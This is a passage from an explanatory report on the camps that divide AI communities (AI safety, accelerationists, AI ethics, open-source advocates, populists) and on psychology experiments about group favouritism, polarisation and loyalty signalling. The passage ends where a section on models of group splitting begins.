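# How Technology Communities Divide over AI: The Main Camps and Why They Polarise

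## The main camps and what each wants

The people who build, study and criticise artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how powerful it will become, how fast it should advance and who should control it. Since the 1990s many of them have formed camps, groups of people who share a view of AI, recognise one another as allies and have some institutions, funding or meeting places in common. The best known are AI safety, the accelerationists and AI ethics. Members of the AI safety camp fear above all that advanced AI will escape human control or cause a catastrophe. Accelerationists want AI as fast as possible and oppose most regulation. Members of the AI ethics camp care most about the harm AI already causes, such as discrimination, the exploitation of workers and the growing power of a few companies. Smaller groups include advocates of open-source AI, scholars who see AI as a normal technology,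 and populists of the left and the right who distrust the industry.

Members of these camps often distrust one another, for which there are two broad explanations. The social explanation is that people want to belong to a group, have standing in it and show others which side they are on (signalling). The rival explanation is that people hold different beliefs about AI or have different things to gain and lose from it.

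### Where the camps came from

AI safety grew out of a group that wanted AI sooner. Justen's primer for journalists, *A guide to the AI tribes*, starts the story around 1995 with a mailing list called the Extropians. Its subscribers were transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome human biological limits. They included Nick Bostrom, who later wrote the book *Superintelligence*, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and a teenager named Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Sites*, a post to the list, Yudkowsky (1996) announced a web page that offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to get to the singularity as fast as possible. The singularity is the point at which minds smarter than humans appear and the future becomes impossible to predict. Tim Freeman, a reader, objected that the goal should be to reach it with the highest probability, whatever the date.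 In *Interim purpose*, Yudkowsky (1996) replied that the quickest route was also the surest, and wrote of the superhuman minds to come, "The Powers will be ethical."

That confidence took about six years to break. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes growing up with a clear line between Good Guys (scientists and engineers) and Bad Guys (those who had once opposed vaccination and steam engines). He saw anyone who took the middle position, that technology was fine if properly regulated, as a pretender to wisdom. His first doubt came in 1997 or 1998, during an argument over whether anyone could defend against weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, when he realised that the survival of intelligent life was at stake. He kept his old plan, now on the grounds that AI had to arrive before nanotechnology, because a more cautious position would have felt like joining the pretenders.

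Yudkowsky later showed some caution in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which set out how one might design a benevolent AI. But *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) places the real reversal in late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals, worked out what they would have done, and stopped. He blames part of the delay on status, because anyone trying to build human-level AI who admitted "I'm not ready to write code" lost standing at once. He wrote this account years later and had a lesson to teach, though the 1996 posts confirm where he began. If the account is right, argument changed his mind, but loyalty and status slowed the change.

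Yudkowsky's blogging led to LessWrong, a web forum that opened in 2009 for self-described rationalists, people who want to reason better. Some people who now build AI passed through the same circle. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, reportedly ran a LessWrong reading group while working at the payments company Stripe. According to Justen, Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel in 2010, and within weeks Thiel gave them their first major investment. Sam Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI in 2015 because they did not want DeepMind's Demis Hassabis to control AI alone.

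The money came mostly from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good. It began among philosophers in Oxford and at first concentrated on extreme poverty. As its leading thinkers gave more weight to people not yet born, they turned to existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. By 2019 they ranked rogue AI as the most pressing such risk. The movement's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, took up AI risk late. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky published a sharply critical assessment of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012. Open Philanthropy made AI risk an official grant area in 2016 and has since directed more than $530 million to the cause.

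AI ethics formed separately in the mid-2010s, among researchers at universities and AI companies who studied whether software treats people fairly. Justen singles out 2016 research that found racial bias in facial recognition and in tools for prison sentencing. The field gained its own annual conference on fairness, accountability and transparency (FAccT), and its own centres, such as the AI Now Institute.

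The two lineages became rivals after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Safety organisations had warned about AI for years and were well placed to use the sudden public interest. Researchers in AI ethics asked why speculative dangers were getting attention when present harms were not. A new pro-technology movement dismissed catastrophic risks as fantasy.

### Beliefs, policies and money

People in the AI safety camp think that superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, may come soon and that nobody yet knows how to control it. They agree much less about what to do. Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to "shut it all down". A more moderate wing, which includes Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the AI company Anthropic, wants binding rules for the leading companies, outside testing and technical research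 while development continues. The stricter wing regards Anthropic as part of the problem. Since 2023 the camp has gained Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, and has taken up job loss and the concentration of power as well as extinction. Its institutions include the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, which in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

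Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) named two rich backers of the Future of Life Institute: Musk, who gave it $10 million in 2015, and its co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype. AI companies now give money too. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI factions*, a Higher Ground Institute guide, that Anthropic gave $40 million to a political nonprofit on the safety side.

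The best-known form of accelerationism is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which appeared on Twitter in late 2022 and drew its creed from thermodynamics. Its supporters also argue, more practically, that regulation gives governments dangerous powers, that established companies use talk of safety to win rules that shut out smaller rivals, and that every delay leads to deaths that better technology would have prevented. Marc Andreessen, of the venture capital firm a16z, and Garry Tan, of the start-up investor Y Combinator, spread milder versions. Fewer people use the name e/acc now than in 2024, but the tech right, the investors and founders allied with the Trump administration, have taken up its outlook. They want a single federal law that overrides state laws. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, is their main figure in government, and Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love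 AI safety* also names Musk, Thiel and Senator Ted Cruz.

Some of the same people appear on both sides. Musk signed the 2023 call for a pause. Brockman, from the LessWrong reading group, and Anna Brockman are among the largest donors to the tech right's election network, along with Andreessen and a16z's co-founder Ben Horowitz. In *The Devil You Know*, Leicht doubts that the tech right's influence will last, because it offers the president expertise, ideas and business ties but, unlike the Christian right, does not bring a bloc of voters.

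AI ethics researchers focus on people whom AI systems already harm, such as a defendant whom biased software scores as dangerous or a contractor in Kenya who does traumatic work for OpenAI at low pay. They want companies to disclose how their systems work and to answer for the results. Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru helped to create "model cards", now a common way to document an AI model, and the Biden White House drew on the camp's work for its 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Other leading members include Meredith Whittaker, Safiya Umoja Noble and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League. The 2023 Schneier on Security essay *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* notes that many of the camp's leaders are women, people of colour or LGBTQ, though nobody has counted. Many members have worked at universities or in company research groups.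 Gage credits the camp with influence but finds no political spending.

Advocates of open-source AI want developers to publish their models so that anyone can download, inspect and change them. Brooks and Dupuis (2025), in *AI discourse analyzed*, summarise the camp's belief that if a few closed companies hold the technology, they will misuse it and stifle invention, while openness lets more people find the flaws. The camp wants regulation to cover what people do with AI, not the models themselves, so it opposes licences and special rules for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, is the camp's hub, and companies that release open models, such as Meta and Mistral, pay for much of what the camp uses. The camp's allies want different things. Gage, in the September edition of *The AI Factions*, points out that a16z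 uses "democratize AI" to mean deregulated open source, while Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, uses it to mean public ownership and access.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, named the "normal technology" view in an April 2025 essay. They expect AI to transform society as electricity and the internet did, and they reject the idea that it is a separate species or an imminent superintelligence. They would rather make institutions resilient to accidents and misuse than restrict who may build powerful models. Two years before the essay, they criticised the call for a pause as a distraction from real problems. Justen argues that their view has readers and opponents but no movement, because nobody holds conferences, lobbies or spends millions to promote it.

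The central question for the left populists is "who has power?", and what AI can do comes second. Gage says they think most people are open to the technology but object to the oligarchy, corruption and climate damage that come with it. Many of them campaign for a moratorium on new data centres, partly to force wider rules, and some favour a "token tax" to get the AI companies to negotiate. Technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors fund them. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, helps lead one of their groups, Tomorrow Together.

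The right populists include Steve Bannon, Marjorie Taylor Greene and Tucker Carlson. They already distrusted Big Tech, and they now also fear what AI will do to jobs, children, family life and religion. They have fought the tech right's attempts to stop states from regulating AI. One of their institutions is the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Michael Toscano, a senior fellow there, complained in Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that the president's main adviser on AI represented Big Tech against the base. Another group, Humans First, says it speaks for that base. A source familiar with the administration said in Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) that nobody in the group has any access or influence in the White House. According to Gage, right populists put no campaign money into the 2026 elections.

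### What the camps call one another

"Doomer" means a person who expects AI to end in catastrophe, usually with some mockery. Accelerationists use it, but so do people who dislike accelerationism. *AI Doomer Doublethink*, from Internet of Bugs, sides with neither camp and calls AI harmful as it stands today, yet still calls the safety camp "Doomers". Journalists have made the word close to neutral. Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence*, for example, uses "AI doomers" and "accelerationists" as plain descriptions. Safety advocates themselves talk of "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability of disaster. "Decel", short for decelerationist, has stayed closer to its original use as an accelerationist insult for anyone who would slow AI down, for whatever reason.

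Labels of this kind leave little room for moderate positions. *The ideologies fighting for the soul (and future) of AI* contains a complaint that there is no short way to ask for more guardrails without seeming to want the government to lock down AI research. Critics in AI ethics use the label TESCREAL, an acronym that Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined for transhumanism, Extropianism, effective altruism and four related philosophies. It puts doomers and accelerationists in the same family of ideologies.

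How people use the word "safety" shows which camp they belong to. According to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, a reprint of a 2023 *Washington Post* guide, the word once referred to practical matters such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. Gage now finds four meanings. Safety advocates mean the risk of extinction, ethics researchers mean bias and discrimination, right populists mean the protection of children, and the tech right sees the word as an excuse for rules that favour big companies. Two people who both demand "AI safety" may therefore want different laws.

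### Why the maps count differently

Several writers have tried to list the camps, and no two lists match. The table compares three of these lists with the groups that Brooks and Dupuis found on Twitter.

| Map | What it counts | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Semafor, March 2023 | Worries about AI | Killer robots; job loss; bias; privacy; national security |
| Justen, to December 2025 | Communities | AI safety; ethics and bias ("Bluesky AI"); e/acc; tech right; MAGA base |
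| Gage, November 2026 | Political actors | Tech right; AI safety; AI ethics; AI populists; MAGA populists; pragmatists |
| Brooks and Dupuis, November 2025 | Similar views in tweets | Pragmatic safety establishment; high p(doom)ers; frontier capability maximisers; open-source democratisers; paradigm sceptics |

Despite its headline about factions, Semafor's article mainly lists five worries about AI. One person can hold all five, and sharing a worry doesn't make people allies. The article also mentions four loose factions: people who want to race ahead, people who want caution, people who focus on social problems and people who want to stop.

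Justen sets a stricter test. Members of a "tribe" must see AI as more than a product or a day job, share core beliefs, feel camaraderie and share some infrastructure, such as events, funders or forums. The normal-technology view fails the test because it lacks shared infrastructure. China hawks fail it because everyone in Washington wants to "beat China", and people invoke that goal for opposite policies. Safety advocates say regulation will help beat China because it builds trust and so speeds adoption, while the tech right says freedom from regulation will. The guide discloses that Justen's employer receives money from Coefficient Giving, and it tells the history of AI safety at greater length than that of any other camp.

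Gage defines the camps by who acts in politics, so pragmatists who shape the text of bills count as one whether or not they feel any camaraderie. This approach also splits the left, separating AI ethics researchers from populists who object more to AI's owners than to the technology. Justen instead includes AI ethics in a broad coalition that largely loathes AI products, and names it after the social network Bluesky. The two accounts differ partly because of when they were written. Gage presented the AI populists in September 2026 as a sixth faction that was still gathering members.

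The Twitter analysis starts from data, but it still depends on choices like these. Brooks picked about 50 accounts by hand, followed the links between accounts to find others with authority on AI, removed organisations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers, and collected about 400,000 tweets from the top 740 or so. An AI model then summarised each account's views and used the summaries to sort the accounts into five groups. Brooks and Dupuis report no check against human readers, and Dupuis's companion study of other platforms found that its model sometimes took jokes and sarcasm literally. Starting from hand-picked accounts also leads to insiders, so safety advocates fill two of the five groups and populists none. The analysis does add a separate open-source group, which neither Justen nor Gage lists.

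The maps describe an elite, and the camps may hardly exist outside it. *Memes > Doom*, a Free Systems study of 25,000 TikTok and YouTube videos, found people who mostly adopt AI and talk about its immediate, personal effects.

*The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public* reduces the camps to doomers, realists and boosters, and shows that any two can side against the third, so the camps also do not lie along one line from "for" to "against". Doomers and realists agree that AI carries serious risks. Realists and boosters agree that extinction should not be a big worry now. Boosters and doomers agree that something like human-level AI could be only a few years away. Camps form an alliance when they want the same decision for different reasons and work together to get it, but an alliance on one question does little to predict whether they will ally on the next.

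### Polarisation, affective polarisation and sorting

In *VET*, a framework for classifying claims about AI, Morris (2026) calls public discourse on AI polarised. The word can refer to several processes. In the strict sense, a group polarises when its members move towards opposed positions, leaving fewer people in between. Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of the other side, which can grow even when opinions don't change. Sorting occurs when separate opinions and identities line up, so that knowing one lets you predict the rest.

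Suppose eight people, four each in camps A and B, rate how strictly the state should regulate AI (0 to 10) and how warmly they feel towards the other camp (0 to 100). Each of the last three rows changes one thing from the first row.

| | Answers in camp A | Answers in camp B | Warmth towards the other camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4, 4, 6, 6 | 4, 4, 6, 6 | 50 |
| Polarisation only | 1, 1, 9, 9 | 1, 1, 9, 9 | 50 |
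| Sorting only | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 50 |
| Affective polarisation only | 4, 4, 6, 6 | 4, 4, 6, 6 | 20 |

In the second row, opinions are much further apart, but knowing a person's camp still doesn't help predict their answer. In the third row, four people have changed camps and nobody has changed their opinion. The average was 5 in both camps and is now 4 in one and 6 in the other, so an outsider who saw only the averages might conclude that people had changed their minds. In the last row, the two camps still give identical answers but have come to dislike each other.

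Opinions on AI show early signs of sorting by party. Dupuis compared posts about AI on Bluesky, whose users lean left, and Truth Social, whose users lean right. Bluesky users mostly dismissed AI as hype and treated using it as a moral failing, while Truth Social users were more curious and more divided. The two groups were similar on other questions, such as their distrust of technology billionaires and fear of surveillance. The Truth Social sample was small, and Dupuis judged the divide mild by the standards of American politics.

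The six splits examined in detail run from the smallest group to the largest: one company (OpenAI), one movement (AI safety), one research field, one profession (programmers), one industry and one country's national politics. This range makes it possible to test whether identity, status and signalling are scale-independent mechanisms, meaning that they work the same way in a group of ten, a profession or a nation. If they are, they should leave traces in all six splits, even where differences of belief or interest seem enough to explain the division.

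## Experiments on how people take sides

For more than seventy years, psychologists have studied how groups divide, mostly with schoolchildren, students and voters, and hardly ever with people who argue about AI. They found that it takes very little for people to favour their own side, but they also found conditions in which people don't. Both findings are relevant to whether identity, status and signalling explain the AI camps.

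### Minimal groups

When Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist at the University of Bristol, began these experiments, hostility between groups was usually explained by a history of conflict or a clash of interests. Tajfel planned to start with groups that had neither and add one factor at a time until discrimination appeared, but it appeared before he had added any. *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination*, his 1970 article in Scientific American, includes the summary that "the mere fact of division into groups is enough" to cause discrimination.

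Tajfel and three colleagues, who published the details in 1971, recruited boys of 14 and 15 who knew one another from school. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes how the boys either guessed the number of dots shown on a screen or chose between paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky. The experimenters then told each boy privately that his answers had put him in a particular group, though they had actually assigned him at random. He never learned who else was in his group.

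Next the boys shared out money. In the painting version, according to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel discrimination between social groups study*, 48 boys sat in separate cubicles and awarded points worth a tenth of a penny each. Each page of a booklet listed pairs of amounts, one for each of two other boys, and the boy had to pick one pair. He knew the two only by code number and group, and he could never award points to himself. Blank's *Identifying Dominant Allocation Strategies of Individuals in the Minimal Group Paradigm* (2003) reproduces a well-known set of thirteen pairs, six of which illustrate the choice.

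| Points for a boy in one's own group | Points for a boy in the other group | Own group's lead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 17 |
| 12 | 11 | 1 | 23 |
| 13 | 13 | 0 | 26 |
| 16 | 19 | −3 | 35 |
| 19 | 25 | −6 | 44 |

Giving 19 points to a boy in the chooser's own group and 25 to a boy in the other group would have earned the most points both for the chooser's group and for the two boys combined. Brown (2011), in *Prejudice*, reports that the average choice fell between 13/13 and 12/11, which gave the boy in the chooser's own group six or seven fewer points and the two boys combined 18 to 21 fewer. On another page, where every pair of numbers added up to 23, the average choice gave the chooser's own group 13 or 14 points and the other group 9 or 10.

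An average preference for beating the other group over being well off can come from a slight lean in everyone or a strong lean in a few. In his own experiment, Blank sorted the 32 participants by the strategy that dominated their choices. About half (15.5, because he split ties) went for equal shares, 7 for the biggest lead over the other group and only 1 for the highest total. Another 6.5 mostly kept the total low, and 2 favoured the other group. Nearly everyone gave up joint gain, but more of them did so to keep shares equal than to get ahead. Some of the apparent fairness may be noise, since people who choose at random also look fair on this measure.

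The basic favouritism is robust. Brown counts more than 20 replications in several countries. *Testing the generalizability of minimal group attitudes* (Straka, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) found it among 716 American children aged four to six. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues describe a 2025 comparison of 20 countries that found it in all of them, to varying degrees, and an earlier study in which Americans showed more of it than Japanese participants. The favouritism grows when people believe they chose their group or when experimenters stress loyalty, and it shrinks when experimenters stress equality. Its link to attitudes towards real groups is less certain. Straka and colleagues found no relationship between children's bias towards a made-up group and their racial preferences.

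Labels also make the differences between groups look larger. In a 1963 experiment that Brown describes, Tajfel and Wilkes showed people eight lines, each a little under a centimetre longer than the last. When the four shorter lines carried the letter A and the four longer ones the letter B, people judged the gap between the longest A and the shortest B to be about two centimetres, twice its real size. Most of their other estimates stayed accurate. J. Richard Eiser later got a similar result when he attributed opinions about drug use to two different newspapers. If the same happens with opinions about AI, two moderates with similar views will seem further apart once listeners know that one belongs to the safety camp and the other to the accelerationists.

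### Identity or expected favours

Tajfel and John Turner explained the boys' choices with social identity theory. People draw part of their self-respect from the groups they belong to, so they want those groups to compare well with others. On this account, the boys compete for status even though neither group has anything the other needs, so 19 points against the other group's 25 is a defeat, while 12 against 11 is a small win.

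The theory implies that favouring one's own group should make a person feel better. Lemyre and Smith tested this in 1985 and found higher self-esteem in people who had had the chance to discriminate than in people who had only learned which group they were in. *Social Identity Theory's Self-Esteem Hypothesis*, a 1998 review by Rubin and Hewstone, found little support for the reverse prediction, that people with low self-esteem discriminate more. High-status groups discriminate more than low-status ones in some experiments and less in others.

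The main rival to the self-esteem explanation is that people treat a group as a circle whose members do one another favours, and give to it because they expect something back. This could have happened in Tajfel's experiment, because each boy's earnings depended on what the others awarded him. In a test of the idea with 73 participants, when people were told that their partner didn't know which group they were in, and so could not favour them as a fellow member, they cooperated no more with a partner from their own group than with one from the other.

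In pooled results from many cooperation experiments, people favour their own group by about 0.42 of a standard deviation when each person's outcome depends on what the other does, and by 0.19 when one person simply gives and the other receives. Expecting favours in return therefore seems to explain a good part of the effect, but people still favour their own group somewhat when they can expect nothing back.

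Eliane Deschrijver and Richard Ramsey doubt that groups are needed to explain the rest. The University of Sydney's *Discrimination can arise from individual, random differences* (2025) reports their seven experiments with more than 1,400 people in the United Kingdom. Participants chose a painting, estimated a number of dots or tossed a coin, then learned one other person's result and gave that person money. On average they gave 43.1 per cent more to someone whose result matched their own, even when both had merely tossed the same side of a coin. A defender of social identity theory could reply that two people who both toss heads already feel like a group. Ramsey suggests a simpler explanation, that noticing a difference triggers a conflict signal in the brain and some bad feeling.

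It is hard to tell whether people in the AI camps are loyal because they expect favours or because they care about belonging. Camps have grants, jobs and invitations to hand out, so either motive would keep a person loyal. If a camp could no longer do anything for its members, only those who cared about belonging would stay loyal.

### Robbers Cave and the camp that failed

Muzafer Sherif, a Turkish-American psychologist, thought that groups turn hostile when they compete for something that only one of them can have. He tested this theory at three boys' summer camps, which Behavioral Scientist's *Journey to Robbers Cave* lists as Happy Valley in Connecticut (1949), Middle Grove in New York State (1953) and Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma (1954).

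The last of these became famous. Sherif's team brought 22 white, middle-class boys, about 11 years old, to the park and kept them in two groups that at first didn't know about each other. For about a week the groups swam, hiked and cooked separately, and named themselves the Eagles and the Rattlers. In the second stage the staff announced a tournament with prizes only for the winners. The groups competed at baseball and tug-of-war, then moved on to night raids and fistfights, as the podcast Art of Manliness recounts.

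In the third stage the staff tried to make peace. Shared meals and films only gave the boys more chances to fight. The staff then set problems that neither group could solve alone. The water supply failed, a film cost more than one group could pay, and a truck carrying food would not start, so both groups pulled it with the tug-of-war rope. Hostility fell over several days of this. When the researchers asked the boys to name their friends, Eagles made up 36 per cent of the Rattlers' choices, up from about 6 per cent, and Rattlers made up 23 per cent of the Eagles' choices, up from about 8 per cent.

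Gina Perry, an Australian psychologist and writer, went through Sherif's archive, interviewed the surviving boys and staff, and published the results in her book *The Lost Boys*. *The view from the boys* (Perry, 2014) describes a reunion of two Rattlers, Bill Snipes and Ovis Smith, who had last seen each other at the camp 59 years before. Her larger discovery was that Sherif had run a nearly identical study the year before the camp, in 1953, then aborted and suppressed it when it did not go to plan, according to the Australian Book Review.

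At Middle Grove, the boys had made friends before the staff split them into Panthers and Pythons. The staff took and damaged the boys' belongings to start a quarrel, but the groups didn't blame each other and eventually suspected the adults. Calling the study "suppressed" may be a little strong, since the psychologist Frances Cherry discussed it in 1995. According to PsyBlog, she thought the boys rebelled because they understood that the experimenters were manipulating them. Perry also found that the staff had steered events at Robbers Cave. Sanai, who reviewed Perry's book for the *Spectator*, writes that adults covertly intervened to produce the anger Sherif wanted to see.

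These results weaken Sherif's theory but don't refute it. The boys in Tajfel's experiments favoured their own group with no prize to compete for, so competition isn't necessary for favouritism. Middle Grove suggests that it isn't sufficient for hostility either, at least among boys who were already friends. Comparing two camps can't prove that the friendships made the difference, because the boys and the place also differed.

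Laboratory work supports the idea that ties across a boundary reduce bias between groups. Brown describes an experiment in which boys and girls played games around a table, and each sex thought it had done better than the other. When the experimenters gave a second set of children red and blue pens, so that each colour group contained both boys and girls, the bias disappeared. Outside the laboratory, one division often outweighs the rest. In Bangladesh, Miles Hewstone and colleagues found that people rated others mainly by religion, whatever nationality or language they shared. Sorting removes ties that cut across groups. If a programmer's view of AI came to match the views of their party, employer and friends, they would have fewer reasons to think well of anyone on the other side.

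### Why like-minded groups drift

Tajfel and Sherif studied relations between groups, but discussion within a group can also move it away from others. When people who already lean one way discuss a question together, they tend to end up leaning further that way. Psychologists call this group polarisation. Because it happens within a single group, two groups that start on opposite sides can move apart without ever meeting.

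Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, showed this with about 60 people in Colorado, divided into ten groups, usually of six. Half the groups came from liberal Boulder and half from conservative Colorado Springs, and the researchers screened people to make sure they fitted their city's reputation. Each group discussed whether the United States should sign a treaty on global warming, whether employers should practise affirmative action, and whether same-sex couples should have civil unions. Everyone recorded their own opinion anonymously before and after the discussions.

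The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three questions and the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative. People in Colorado Springs started out close to neutral on the climate treaty and finished firmly against it. Members of each group also came to agree with one another more. Before the discussions, many people in one city held views similar to those of people in the other, but far fewer did afterwards. The final ratings were anonymous, so people were not just saying what the rest of their group wanted to hear. However, the study had no mixed groups for comparison and did not follow people long enough to show whether the change lasted.

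One explanation is that people care about their standing in a group, and most like to see themselves as holding the admired view at least as firmly as the people around them. A member of a safety group who thinks of herself as unusually worried about AI may find that the others are just as worried, so she can stay above the average only by worrying more. If everyone does this, the average rises. Yudkowsky's account of his youth among technology enthusiasts is somewhat similar, because he avoided the cautious position partly out of dislike for the people who held it.

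The other explanation relies only on the arguments people hear. Suppose each of six people knows two arguments for strict regulation and one against, and no two people know the same ones. After a full discussion, each knows twelve arguments for and six against, so the surplus in favour has grown from one to six. A person whose confidence depends on that surplus will become much more confident, even if they don't care what the others think of them. If all six had started with the same three arguments, they would have heard no new ones in the discussion.

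Experimenters can separate the influence of other people's positions from that of their arguments by presenting only one or the other. Opinions shift in both cases. Isenberg (1986), in *Group Polarization*, pooled studies of each kind and found that arguments had the larger effects. A move to the extremes in the AI camps is therefore weak evidence of status-seeking. People who read the same forum every day could reach an extreme view in good faith, because they rarely see counterarguments there.

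### Odd beliefs as marks of loyalty

John Tooby, one of the founders of evolutionary psychology, goes further in *Coalitional Instincts* (2017), a short essay for the website Edge, and treats some beliefs as signals of group membership. He argues that life without allies was dangerous for our ancestors, so the wish to belong comes before any agreement about policy. To be accepted, people have to show that they support the group over its rivals. In his view, exaggerated or strange claims show this better than plain, useful truths, because any honest person might state a truth, while an outsider has no reason to make a strange claim.

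This follows from Bayes' rule, under which evidence counts more towards a hypothesis the less likely it would be if the hypothesis were false. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that a speaker belongs to a camp or doesn't. If 90 per cent of members and 80 per cent of outsiders would say that AI systems make mistakes, hearing it raises the probability of membership only from 50 to 53 per cent. If 30 per cent of members and 1 per cent of outsiders would say that AI is certain to kill everyone, hearing that raises it from 50 to 97 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that a statement doesn't have to be false to be a good signal of membership, only rare among outsiders.

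Tooby argues that the further a statement is from neutral truth, the better it affirms identity, so groups come to sound more divided than their actual policy disagreements would make them. He and his co-authors make a similar case in *Evolutionary Psychology of Conflict and Functions of Falsehood* (Petersen et al., 2020). Other psychologists had explained false beliefs about one's own group as a way to avoid painful truths. Petersen et al. argue that people also adopt and spread falsehoods because these are useful in a conflict.

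Tooby ends the essay with a warning to scientists: "Forming coalitions around scientific or factual questions is disastrous". Members of a political party united by a religious creed can change their minds about the climate without becoming bad members, but anyone who doubts the scientific claim that unites a group risks losing friends, job offers and a place in the group. The warning applies especially to the AI camps, several of which have formed around such questions, including how soon AI will surpass humans and whether anyone will be able to control it.

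Tooby's idea is attractive but hard to test, because a defender can call any odd belief a signal and any ordinary one practical knowledge. A fair test would measure beforehand how many outsiders hold each belief, then check whether members repeat the rare ones more often than the common ones. It would also need to allow for members who hold a rare belief because the outsiders are wrong. In the 1990s almost nobody outside a few mailing lists took smarter-than-human machines seriously, so talking about them was an excellent way to signal membership, but that was not evidence for or against the machines being built.

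If people express a belief mainly to show loyalty, they should give it up more readily when a wrong answer costs them money. A belief that survived such a penalty would look sincere, which would count against Tooby's theory. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), Bullock, Gerber and colleagues paid Americans small sums for correct answers to factual questions on which the parties differ. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank sharply, which favours Tooby, but it didn't close.

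If opinions serve as badges, they are meant to be seen, so members should also sound more extreme in public than in private. A camp that regularly softened its claims in public to win over strangers would fit this explanation poorly.

The theory also predicts that groups will punish members who change their minds. Six experiments in France and the United States tested a related effect, whether people judge a deviant in their own group more harshly than one in another group, and found no substantial difference. These results do not support the idea of a special penalty for disloyalty, though they leave open whether groups punish deviants at all. Yudkowsky's reversal on the singularity also fits poorly with the strongest version of the theory, because he gave up the belief that had defined his circle and went on to lead a movement built on the opposite fear.

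Loyalty may also not be the only way people choose a side. LessWrong's page on coalitional instincts quotes a rival account by Peter DeScioli and Robert Kurzban, which considers how bystanders respond to a quarrel. If they all back whoever has the higher status, the fight ends quickly, but powerful people can then exploit everyone else. Backing friends instead keeps power more balanced, but it splits the bystanders and makes the fight worse. DeScioli and Kurzban propose that moral judgement developed to avoid both problems, because bystanders who look at what each party did can agree on a side whoever the parties are. On their view, people in an AI camp should sometimes turn against an ally who has broken a promise or lied, which is harder to explain on Tooby's account.

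Even if Tooby is right, groups have some choice in how their members show loyalty. According to the blog Conversable Economist, wearing a sports team's colours is one way to do so, and it does less harm than sending vitriolic messages on social media.

### Hostile posts and reranked feeds

In laboratory experiments, people discriminate mostly by favouring their own side, and active dislike of the other side adds little. But the psychologist Mina Cikara and others found in 2020 that Americans hated their political opponents more than they liked their allies, according to Harvard Magazine (2024). This pattern was about a decade old at most. Americans also overestimated how much their opponents hated them. Cikara and her colleagues think the hatred reinforces itself, because people who expect it from the other side respond with more of their own.

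Such hostility attracts attention on social media. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group Animosity Drives Engagement on Social Media*, analysed about 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. Posts about the opposing party spread about twice as widely as posts about the author's own party. Each additional word referring to the other side, such as one of its politicians' names, was associated with a 67 per cent increase in the odds of the post being shared. On average, this effect was nearly five times as strong as that of negative emotional words. On Facebook, words about the other side also predicted "angry" reactions, while words about one's own side predicted "love" reactions.

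The result fits the idea of signalling, since people who share an attack on opponents show their followers where they stand. But Rathje and colleagues only observed behaviour, so other explanations remain possible. For example, politicians may write about their opponents most on days with important news, and people may share the posts for the news.

*Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 volunteers who used X, formerly Twitter, during the 2024 presidential campaign. The volunteers installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed before they saw it, so the researchers didn't need the company's cooperation. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms, and the extension moved these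 down the feed for some people and up for others. Each group was compared with a control group that saw its usual ranking.

People who saw less hostility felt a little over two points warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt cooler by about as much. Democrats and Republicans reacted alike. Two points is a small change for one person, but Piccardi and colleagues compare it to about three years of change across the country. The experiment's ten days were too short to show whether the effect would add up over months or fade as people got used to the new feed.

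Other changes to the feed have had less effect. For *Like-minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) worked with Facebook's owner, Meta, on an experiment with more than 23,000 people during the 2020 election. For three months they cut what some users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, and found no measurable change in feelings towards the other party. The two experiments differ in platform, year and method, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that how posts talk about the other side affects people's feelings more than how many posts come from their own side.

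## Models of why groups of any size split

Experiments show how people behave once they know which side they are on, whereas modellers assume a simple rule for how people treat one another and work out what happens when everyone follows it. In several of these models, a group splits even though nobody wants it to. The split requires neither the favouritism that Tajfel's schoolboys showed nor any wish to signal loyalty.

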